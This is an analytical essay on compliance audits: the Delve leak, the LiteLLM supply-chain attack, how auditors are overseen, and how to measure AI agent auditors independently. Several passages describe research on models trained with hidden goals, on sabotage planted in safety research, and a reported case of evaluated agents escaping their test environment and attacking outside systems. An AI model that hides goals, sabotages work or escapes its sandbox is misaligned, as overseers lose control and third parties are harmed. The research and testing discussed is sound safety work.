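A careful reader could have spotted some problems without any leak. DeepDelver found that management claimed coverage of all five SOC 2 categories in its statement in Accorp's Type II reports, while the tests covered only security. The odd result about cyber insurance was also visible in the reports. A hospital that read one of these reports closely would have had good reason to call the auditor.

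DeepDelver also examined 322 public "trust pages", where Delve's customers advertised their security. All but one listed the same 51 controls. DeepDelver's own page showed every control as complete before the company had done any work, so a prospective client would have learned nothing about the company's security from it.

### The attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source library for connecting software to language models. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, LiteLLM's maker, BerriAI, had obtained SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve. In late March 2026, attackers got hold of the credentials used to publish LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python packages. They released two versions containing code that stole passwords and access keys.

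The malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, but many systems download new versions automatically. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including video interviews and identity documents. Mercor was not a Delve customer.

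A sound audit would probably not have prevented the attack by itself, but it might have made it less likely. A SOC 2 report on BerriAI's paid service could have left out the process for releasing the free library. If the audit did cover it, a good auditor would have asked who could publish a new version, where the company kept the credentials, and whether a second person had to approve each release. If the auditor had found that one stored key was enough to publish, and BerriAI had then required a second approval, the attackers would have needed another way in.

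Even an auditor who copied no conclusions from a template would have missed this if they checked only that BerriAI had a written policy on credentials. A simple precaution by Mercor would have protected it more directly than any audit of BerriAI could. If Mercor had waited a day before installing new versions of outside software, it would not have installed these two.

Context AI, another Delve customer, also had a security incident. A sound audit could have helped if the attackers exploited a weakness in a system it covered, such as an administrator's account without MFA, but it would have helped much less if they came in through a supplier or a system outside its scope.

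Two incidents are weak evidence that Delve's customers were less secure than other companies. Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers. At the 1.21% claim rate of Coalition's smallest clients, 1,700 companies would make about 20 cyber insurance claims a year, even if all of them had been honestly audited. Journalists were also watching Delve's customers closely by then, so they were more likely to report an incident at one of them and mention Delve. A fair test would compare the incident rate of all Delve's customers with that of similar companies on other platforms.

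### The legal position

White and Beltran v. Mercor, a lawsuit in a federal court in northern Texas, connects Delve to the LiteLLM attack. An amended complaint dated April 5, 2026 names Mercor, Delve and BerriAI as defendants. It alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports and that LiteLLM's certifications gave companies such as Mercor false confidence in the library.

The figure of 494 fabricated reports matches DeepDelver's count of SOC 2 drafts, so it is probably not independent evidence. It also counts every draft file as a fabricated report, although some were apparently tests. The plaintiffs treat LiteLLM's decision to leave Delve and seek new certification through a rival, Vanta, as an implicit acknowledgement that the old certifications were inadequate. But a company dealing with a widely reported breach would have wanted a new certifier whatever it thought of the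 old reports. To show that the certifications contributed to the breach, the plaintiffs would need evidence that an honest audit would have led BerriAI to fix the weakness or Mercor to avoid the library.

Other suits concern only Mercor's own security. One alleges that Mercor had no multi-factor authentication and did not encrypt sensitive data, problems that an audit of LiteLLM could not have found. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at least seven class actions against Mercor by April 23.

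Delve lost business and allies before any court had ruled on the claims against it. Inc. reported that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x were moving to rival platforms. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, asked its founders to leave the programme around April 3, according to *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor. ComplianceHub.Wiki noted in April that no court had found any of the defendants liable. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still described the claims as allegations.

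## Who checks the auditors now, and what do they catch?

Other accounting firms, regulators and accreditation bodies all check auditors, but they mostly read the auditor's files and rarely go back to the organization that was audited. They are therefore much more likely to catch an auditor who skipped a test or kept poor records than one whose file looks complete but whose conclusion is wrong.

| Check | What the checker looks at | Who pays | Does the checker re-examine the auditee? |
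|---|---|---|---|
| Independence rules | Nothing routinely, since auditors assess their own conflicts | The auditor | No |
| Peer review of US accounting firms | A few audits, usually every three years | The reviewed firm | No |
| Inspection of public-company audits | 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025 | Public companies and brokers, through a fee | No |
| Accreditation of ISO certifiers | Some files and some live audits | The certifier | Only by watching the auditor at work |

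### Independence rules

The AICPA's code of conduct requires an accounting firm to be independent of any company on which it gives a SOC 2 opinion. A partner who works on the audit can't own shares in the client, for example. But the client may still choose the firm and pay it.

In April 2026 the AICPA published guidance on how its code of conduct applies to accounting firms that do business with compliance platforms. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists arrangements that can threaten an auditor's judgement. A platform may sell a package that includes the audit and set the auditor's fee, or impose a deadline regardless of how much testing the auditor thinks is necessary. It may also supply most of the auditor's clients. Some contracts make auditors pay the platform for access to evidence. Others forbid the auditor and the platform from disparaging each other, which could stop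 the auditor from telling a client that the platform's data is unreliable. Promising a "clean audit" may also break the code, and the auditor is responsible even if the platform wrote the advertisement.

The guidance describes these pressures well, but it interprets existing rules and doesn't ban referrals. Firms must add safeguards against any significant threat or turn down the work, and they decide what is significant. A firm that gets most of its clients from one platform therefore must judge whether that income might sway it. The AICPA also clarified its independence requirements for this kind of engagement, effective June 15, 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy.

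### Peer review

AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) describes peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. If the firm under review does SOC 2 audits, the reviewer must sample some of them. The reviewer reads the files, interviews staff, and rates the firm's quality system as pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. The reviewed firm normally chooses and pays the reviewer, much as an audited organization chooses and pays its auditor. The AICPA warns that a pass gives no assurance about any individual audit.

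The sample can be tiny. If a firm signs 1,000 SOC 2 reports a year and the reviewer reads one file every three years, nobody checks the other 2,999 reports from those three years. A reviewer who sees only one file also can't tell if the same risk assessment appears in all the others.

In May 2026, the AICPA told peer reviewers that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers should ask how the firm uses compliance platforms and whether its timelines are reasonable. If they see warning signs, they may need to select several audits led by different partners, often about five, and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's. Audits with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests don't meet professional standards if the firm has ignored differences between clients.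 The firm may then have to change its quality system or have an outsider review completed audits. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also lists the hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor.

Comparing five files is a good way to catch reports written from a template. If Delve's final reports were as similar as the leaked drafts, a reviewer could have spotted the problem by comparing almost any two of them. But this method often misses occasional bad audits. If a firm does no real testing in 10% of its audits, five files chosen at random will include none of those audits 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

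In what the AICPA calls enhanced oversight, an expert checks a reviewer's work on a particular audit and decides whether the reviewer reached the right conclusion. The expert is three steps from the auditee, so the reviewer and the expert could easily both accept misleading evidence that the original auditor accepted.

The available figures on what peer review finds come from Secureframe, a compliance platform vendor that recommends auditors to its customers and advertises that it checks their peer reviews. Its analysis of public records, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026), covers 261 firms that do SOC 2 audits. Of these, 193 had a public pass, seven had passed with deficiencies and four had failed. Another 31 kept their results private, 17 had ageing or overdue reviews, and nine had never had a review. A new firm normally has 18 months to complete its first review and can sign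 SOC 2 reports in the meantime.

Of the 204 SOC 2 firms with a current public rating, 11 (about 5%) had something other than a clean pass, compared with about 15% of all accounting firms with public ratings. SOC 2 firms may be better than average, or their reviewers may have missed problems because they read too few SOC 2 files. The count probably understates how many SOC 2 firms keep their results private, because Rubbinaccio found some of the firms by searching published review documents, which firms with private results don't have. In the full database, more than half of all firms kept their results private.

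### Warnings from competitors

The AICPA's guidance came after its magazine, Journal of Accountancy, warned in February about "fast and easy" reports. The accountants quoted in the article compete with cheaper firms. One of them, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, also fears that software vendors will move into financial audits next. The AICPA is considering a "SOC Quality Center" whose members could display a badge of quality. This might help buyers, but it would also help established firms defend their prices.

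KPMG has the same interest, but its *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) still gives buyers sensible advice, which is to be wary of controls that the auditor tested mainly by asking staff or by looking at a single example. One security alert shows that the alerting software works, but not that anyone dealt with the alerts for the rest of the year. Buyers can check the audit report for these kinds of tests, whatever they think of KPMG's motives.

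KPMG agrees with the platforms that their tools widen access to SOC 2 and may make it more affordable for small businesses. A ten-person company that runs everything in one cloud account probably does need a much shorter audit than a bank. But wider access helps a hospital that relies on a vendor's report only if a careless vendor would have had trouble getting the same report.

### Inspections of financial audits

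Auditors of US public companies face a stricter check. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created, inspects them. Every year it inspects the firms with the most public-company clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. It chooses which audits to review partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say. Public companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB through a fee that totals $306 million, according to Canadian Accountant, so an audit firm can't switch to a more lenient inspector.

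According to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the audit team, but have no direct access to the audited company's managers or books. They can therefore establish that an auditor had too little evidence for an opinion, but often can't tell whether the opinion was wrong.

The PCAOB published its latest results for the six largest firms in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked sufficient evidence:

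| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all six firms, the rate fell from 26% to 13% in a year, according to CAQ's *Audit Insider* (2026), an industry body's newsletter. Only one of the 312 audits inspected was linked to a company later correcting its accounts. These rates don't apply to audits in general, because inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier.

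The improvement might not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that the Big Four's drop from 20% to 8% was due to chance at one in 14,000, and calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. Inspectors may therefore have become more lenient, or the board may have removed findings after firms objected. EY credits its own results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post calls its suspicions speculative, and the published rates can't show which explanation is right. The PCAOB could test whether inspectors have become more lenient by having current ones reread some 2023 files without seeing the original findings.

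Inspectors found far more problems in audits of brokerage firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported faults in 66% of the audits inspected in 2025. The PCAOB's inspections of public-company audits don't cover SOC 2 work, so nobody has a comparable rate for it. The SOC 2 rate may well be closer to 66% than to 8%, since many SOC 2 auditors are smaller firms that face less scrutiny than the Big Four.

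### Accreditation of ISO certifiers

Certifiers that issue ISO 27001 certificates can seek accreditation from a body such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States. The certifier pays for the accreditation body's assessors to read some of its files and accompany its auditors on some visits to clients.

Unlike peer reviewers and PCAOB inspectors, an assessor on such a visit sees the auditee. But the assessor judges how the auditor works and doesn't repeat the audit. The auditor knows someone is watching and is likely to be more careful than usual. A certifier can generally sell ISO 27001 certificates without accreditation, so anyone relying on a certificate should check that the certifier is accredited. There seems to be no public deficiency rate for ISO certifiers to compare with the PCAOB's.

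### Repeating the auditor's measurements in Gujarat

The best evidence about a stronger check on auditors comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Highly polluting factories there had to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution.

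Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800. Some auditors probably took no measurements at all, even though the existing rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

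The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings, by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
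- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

To score accuracy, Duflo and colleagues calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged the gaps for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. An auditor who matched the engineers exactly scored zero.

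At the end of the second year, the engineers also visited some factories under the old system, whose auditors had not been told to expect back-checks. These are the approximate shares of all pollution readings:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False passes | 29% | 5% |

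The new system therefore cut false passes by about 80%. Under the old system, 44 of every 100 readings were really over the limit, and auditors passed about 29 of them. If auditors rarely failed readings that were within the limit, they caught only about 35% of violations under the old system, compared with about 86% under the new one.

Auditors under the old system had apparently been inventing figures that looked compliant without attracting attention. For fine particles, an air pollutant, they placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Factories knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters harder that day and got accurate low readings, but this doesn't explain why so many readings fell in that range.

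About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the average reduction came from a few very dirty factories. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

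The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many stayed over the limit. They probably cut the most because the regulator was more likely to penalize them severely. Factories at more than ten times the limit faced closure warnings or disconnection from utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for those just over it. Honest audits changed what factories did when someone was likely to act on the results. If a hospital files its vendor's SOC 2 report without reading it, the vendor has little reason to improve, however good the auditor is.

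### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every factory in the new system got all three from the start. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part on its own.

The accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because it began a year later. The pollution levels that auditors reported then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with the trend and with the other factories. That is good evidence that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors under the old system became more accurate after engineers visited one of their factories, presumably because they realised that someone might check the others.

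Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better firms joining the new system, or to firms having more money to spend on all their work.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform work only together. If a regulator only raised the fee, auditors could keep the extra money and change nothing. If it only added back-checks, auditors would still gain clients by being known as lenient. This economic argument is plausible, but the experiment did not show it. The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and a tentative estimate puts its benefits at $7,300. Two years was too short to learn whether back-checkers would start colluding with auditors.

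### What carries over to software that runs thousands of audits

Back-checks carry over best to AI agents, because they compare a verdict with the auditee's actual systems, whether a person or an agent reached it. They may even reveal more about an agent than about a human auditor, because an agent is likely to repeat a mistake across clients. If an agent's verdict fails a back-check, the accounting firm should therefore search all its audits for the same mistake.

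Security is harder than pollution to measure a second time, though. An engineer can sample the same outlet ten days later, but someone checking whether the payroll company closed an account on time last March has to rely on old records, which the company itself keeps. Back-checks would therefore work best on controls that someone can test directly.

Peer review would become cheaper, since another agent could compare all 1,000 of a firm's files instead of five. The PCAOB is already taking advice on using AI in its inspections, according to the CAQ. But the AICPA's guidance lists warning signs chosen for human auditors. Few engagement hours suggest that a person skipped work, but an agent may have read every record in an afternoon. Identical wording across reports is another warning sign, but a language model can run the same generic tests for every client and still write each one a different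 report. A reviewer would have to compare the records the agent opened and the tests it ran.

Independence rules need to cover more when an AI agent does the auditing. The agent owns no shares, but its developer may also sell software to the auditee, and a platform may influence the agent's instructions. The accounting firm should have to treat both as possible conflicts of interest. Changing accounting firms every few years, as Gujarat required, would also achieve less if the old and new firms use the same model.

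Random assignment and central payment would work for software too, since they stop auditees from shopping for a lenient product. The obstacle is that SOC 2 has no equivalent of Gujarat's regulator, which could make factories accept an assigned auditor. An insurer or a group of hospitals could run the system on a small scale by collecting a fee from vendors, choosing the auditors and paying for back-checks. The accuracy bonus should go to the accounting firm, which decides which agent to use and how carefully people review the agent's work.

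### The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire

The same conflict of interest is about to appear in AI safety. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

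Each company hires its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so an auditor could start work before it has definite standards to audit against. There are only six companies, so a specialist auditor that upsets one could lose a sixth of its potential clients. The companies could reduce this conflict of interest by paying into a common fund, letting someone else assign the auditors, and having a second team repeat a random sample of the tests, but none of the deadlines announced so far requires any of this.

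## How can an agent auditor's quality be measured independently?

Outsiders can measure an agent auditor's quality without relying on its own claims, but no single method is enough. They can plant faults and count how many the agent finds, change one piece of evidence and see whether the verdict changes, compare two separate audits, attack systems that the agent passed, or count later breaches. Nobody seems to have published such results for a commercial compliance agent, so most of the evidence comes from agents that examine code, trading records or other AI models.

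### Planting faults

A seeded fault is a defect that a tester plants to see whether an auditor finds it. Because the tester knows where every planted fault is, the share the agent finds is a direct estimate of its sensitivity.

For the payroll company, a tester could build a copy of its cloud account, staff list and policies, and plant 50 faults in it. These might include an extra SSH configuration file that lets root log in even though the main file forbids it, a contractor's account that stayed open for two months, or a backup that nobody can restore. The agent would then audit the copy as it would a client. It should also audit copies without planted faults, since an agent that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

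A test with 50 faults gives only a rough estimate of an agent's sensitivity. If the agent finds 30 of them, its measured sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. With 400 faults and the same detection rate, the interval would be about 55% to 65%. A small test is therefore enough to identify a bad product, but not to rank two decent ones.

Most published tests of auditing agents on planted flaws concern a different kind of audit, in which an agent has to find a hidden bad habit that researchers have trained into a language model. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three such agents. One uncovered a model's hidden goal in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours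 but also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. The third, which writes tests for a named behaviour, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

Anthropic used the hidden-goal task both to develop and to test the first agent, which it warns may have inflated the score. An audit vendor that tunes its agent on its own practice company would have the same problem. Anthropic also says that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise naturally.

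The way testers plant a flaw can matter as much as the agent's skill. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an agent investigate them with various tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool. That tool raised success to over 80% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. In a compliance test, an agent would probably find a wrong line in a settings file more often than a password that six administrators share. A single sensitivity figure therefore means little without a list of the types of fault tested.

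Recent models still miss many planted flaws. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws planted in AI safety research, and human auditors fully identified 17%.

The number of faults also changes the score. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) planted between one and nine vulnerabilities in each file of code. These are the shares that two models found in files written in C:

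| Flaws planted per file | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 70% |
| 3 | 55% | 24% |
| 5 | 44% | 21% |
| 9 | 39% | 15% |

The models, which are now old, tended to stop after reporting a few problems. An agent that works through controls one at a time may not have this weakness, but a tester who packs 50 faults into one small environment to save money could still make an agent look worse than it is. It is safer to spread the faults over about as much evidence as a real audit would contain.

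Planted faults also have to stay secret. If an agent would normally find 60% of 100 faults, but its developer has seen 30 of them and trained it to find those, it will score 72% (all 30, plus 42 of the other 70). Testers can detect this by replacing part of the set before each test and comparing the agent's scores on old and new faults. Once they retire a fault, they can publish it so that others can check whether it was fair.

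Someone other than the vendor should hold the test set used to measure an auditor. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, report that their scanner for AI agent software found 40 of 42 vulnerabilities with six false alarms, while two general-purpose scanners found 10 and 11. They also built the test set, though, and ten of its vulnerabilities involve a type of configuration that neither general-purpose scanner covers. There is no sign that they cheated, but people who write both a scanner's rules and its test set tend to think of the same faults for both.

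An agent may also recognise a test environment and be stricter there than with a client. A tester can reduce this risk by planting a few faults at a real company that has agreed to it, such as an active account for a fictitious contractor recorded as having left in March. The account should have no privileges, so that an attacker who finds it gains nothing. This method can't test whether the agent catches the most serious faults, such as an exposed payroll database, because planting them would put the company at real risk.

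### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired-change test, the tester gives the agent two versions of the same evidence. The verdict should change if the tester breaks the control, but not if the tester only rewords a policy.

At the payroll company, the tester could start with records in which IT closed every account within 24 hours, then make two altered copies. In the first, the tester rewrites the policy in clumsier English. In the second, the tester changes only the records, so that one account was closed nine days late. The agent should pass the original and the clumsy version and fail the late one. An agent that passes everything will be right about the clumsy version but will miss the late account. An agent that judges companies by how professional their documents look will fail the clumsy version and pass the late one.

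Testing an agent with altered audit files works even on real files, with all their gaps and contradictions, because the tester only needs to know which changes should affect a verdict, not the right verdict on every control. The tester should first confirm by direct test that the original control works, because breaking a control that was already broken doesn't show whether the agent can detect the change. The tester should also run the unchanged file several times to see how often the verdicts change anyway. If the agent changes 9% of its verdicts between identical runs and 10% after a rewording, the rewording had little effect.

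Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, ran a test of this type on 100 records of trades and other actions by AI agents, some of them simulated. Each record came in three versions, with zero, one or two broken rules, and two models audited all of them:

| Result | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records in which it reported a problem | 98 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
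| Two-fault records in which it found both | 78 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| Two-fault records in which it found both and reported nothing else | 21 of 100 | 7 of 100 |

DeepSeek's results on the clean records suggest that it reports problems almost everywhere and is often right by accident. Without those records, it would have looked like much the better auditor. In five of six comparisons, adding a second fault also made the models less likely to report the first, though only three of those drops were statistically significant.

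Xue's first version of the test had a mistake in its answer key. To make a fault harder to spot, Xue changed one more field in the record, which broke a second rule, but the key still listed only one fault. The test therefore penalised models for correctly reporting the second. In the new version, two separately written programs had to agree on which rules a record broke before the record was added to the test. A compliance test needs a similar safeguard because controls overlap. Deleting a backup log, for instance, might break the rules on backups, logging and record-keeping.

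Testers should also give the agent exactly the instructions it gets with clients, because instructions can affect how many faults it finds. In Xue's earlier test, naming the rule to check raised the share of target faults found from 30% to 83% for DeepSeek and from 32% to 93% for GLM-5.

Xue also tested whether models are more lenient towards their own work, which an audit firm might worry about when a platform drafts its policies with the same model that audits them. Neither model was noticeably easier on records it had produced. But the test could have detected only a large bias, of about 17 percentage points, and it covered just two models.

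Paired changes can't test whether the agent would find the relevant record in a real audit, because the tester gives it the record.

### Comparing two audits

Both of these methods use faults that the tester created. Capture-recapture estimates how many real faults an auditor missed, even though nobody knows the total. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

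If n1 is the number of faults the first audit finds, n2 the number the second finds and m the number that both find, the estimated total N is:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Suppose one auditor finds 40 faults, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults. If it is equally good at finding the faults that the first missed, its 30 findings are half of all the faults, so there are 60. Together the auditors found 50 different faults, so both missed the other 10. On that estimate, the first auditor's sensitivity is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and the second's is 50%.

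In this method, two auditors examine the same systems over the same period without seeing each other's work. Someone then matches their findings, which takes judgement because "contractor accounts stay open" and "no process for contractor departures" may be the same fault. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method needs counts of what each inspector found alone and what both found, so an audit firm has to keep the lists separate until it has those counts.

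Every finding also needs a check, because false alarms distort the estimate. If 10 of the first audit's 40 findings are false and the second audit reports none of those 10, the correct n1 is 30 and the estimated total falls from 60 to 45.

The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the two auditors are independent, which two agents running on the same model are not. Suppose a company has 100 faults and the model can't recognise 40 of them, perhaps because it misunderstands a rule. Each agent finds 48 of the other 60, and 38 of those are on both lists. The formula gives 48 × 48 ÷ 38, or about 61 faults. The agents have found 58 between them, so the formula implies that they missed about three faults when they actually missed 42. The estimate is too low because the overlap between the lists doesn't reflect the 40 faults that neither agent can recognise.

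Using models from different developers helps somewhat. Kim and colleagues found that models' errors were more alike when they shared a developer or base architecture. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases, so this benefit may shrink. Even across developers, the correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* were several times the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

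*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* compared five models' findings with 24 problems that experts had identified. Eleven of the problems were matched exactly by at least three models, four by two, five by one and four by none. If the models had missed problems independently of one another, at their individual success rates, all five would have missed only about one, so some problems were evidently hard for all of them.

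With several auditors, a common version of capture-recapture estimates the missed faults from the number found by exactly one auditor (f1) and by exactly two (f2):

missed faults ≈ f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

Here that is 25 ÷ 8, or about three, which is close to the true figure of four. Five auditors gave a much better warning than two agents on one model would. When capture-recapture is used in software inspections, a suitable estimate takes at least four inspectors, according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014). But one good result on 24 problems doesn't prove that the formula will work for company audits.

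Auditors can also be too different. If one reads only documents and the other tests only settings, few faults will be on both lists. With 40 and 30 findings and an overlap of five, the formula gives an estimate of 240 faults, which may be far too high. The formula works best when both auditors could in principle find any of the faults but use different methods, such as an agent and an experienced person who each have full access.

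A vote is a poor way to settle disagreements between auditors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Agents can be wrong even when they all agree. In a case described in *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, including some told to attack the claim, endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, but one practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

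Planting faults is another way to estimate the total number of real faults, and it requires only one auditor. Suppose an agent finds 30 of 50 planted faults, or 60%, and 12 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 20 real faults (12 ÷ 0.6), and the agent missed about eight. AuditBench illustrates why that assumption may well not hold.

### Attacking systems that passed

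A relying party mostly wants to know whether an attacker could get in, and the most direct way to find out is to try. Testers would randomly sample systems that the agent passed, get the owners' permission, and attack them with a fixed budget and goal, such as reading one marked record in the payroll database.

The attackers should also target some systems that the agent failed. If they break into 20 of 100 systems that passed and 60 of 100 that failed, the agent's verdict helps predict which systems can be broken into. If they break into 50 of 100 in each group, the verdict doesn't help, even if the agent's individual findings were accurate.

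A break-in isn't always the auditor's fault. The attacker may have used a weakness in a control that the agent wrongly passed, one that appeared after the audit, one on a system that management left out of scope, or one that no rule in the standard covered. Only a wrong pass counts against the agent's accuracy, but a relying party should hear about all four kinds of weakness, because each would let a thief take the same data.

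AI agents have made such tests much more practical. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, a review from NIST and two universities, that by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. Within months, models that anyone can download could also find and confirm flaws on their own. In 2026 the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled, and reports of severe bugs that had been in widely used code for at least ten years increased several-fold.

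The review measures agents by the share of their reported flaws that turn out to be real, because nobody knows how many flaws they miss. It also leaves out weak network settings and attacks that trick staff, which matter a great deal in a compliance audit. An agent that can find a bug in a web server may be worse at persuading a help desk to reset a password.

A failed attack is weak evidence of security. Even if attackers fail against all 30 systems in a sample, they might still be able to break into almost 10% of the population it was drawn from.

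US defence tests offer the longest record of attacks on systems that are subject to compliance rules. DOT&E, the Defense Department office that oversees realistic tests of military equipment, judged six of the 12 systems it assessed in fiscal year 2025 to be "survivable", compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years (*FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). The failures in 2025 were mainly due to cyber weaknesses. But survivability also covers threats such as missiles, and the counts don't separate systems that had passed a compliance review from those that hadn't, so they can't show how much passing a review improves security.

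In its review of fiscal year 2014, DOT&E reported that the Defense Department had got better at following its security policies, for example by installing patches on time. As a result, some beginner and intermediate attacks worked less often. Yet DOT&E still thought it likely that determined attackers could get a foothold in most of the department's networks. Better compliance seems to have helped mainly against less skilled attackers.

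If the attackers testing the audited systems can break into nearly all of them, the results won't distinguish a careful auditor from a careless one. Testers should use attackers of several strengths, or record how much time and computing power each break-in took, since a system that a free tool can break into in ten minutes is much less secure than one that takes a week.

Attackers who are too weak create the opposite problem. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal year 2019 warned of a widening gap between the department's own attack teams and hostile states. Three years later, DOT&E still described its ability to imitate such states as limited by persistent shortages of money and staff. Human-led tests are also expensive. The fiscal year 2020 *Cyber Assessments* put the usual cost of assessing one large exercise at $400,000 to $800,000. A test of a small payroll company would cost far less,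 but still too much to repeat for every SOC 2 report.

Some audit firms want more attack-based evidence. EY's *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting* argues that an annual penetration test may no longer satisfy clients, and recommends continuous automated testing of exposed systems along with periodic tests by skilled people. The argument is sound, though EY would presumably earn more from deeper audits. But if the auditee hires the attackers, it can choose weak ones, just as it can choose a lenient auditor.

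Attack agents also need tight limits. Lbath and colleagues note that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. A tester who ran such an agent without limits against a hospital's vendor could cause the breach the audit was meant to prevent.

### Waiting for breaches

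The final test is whether organisations that an auditor passes suffer fewer breaches than similar ones that another auditor passes. It needs no planted faults or permission to attack anyone, but it does need a great many organisations. To compare breach rates p1 and p2, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good auditors would appear to differ one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%.

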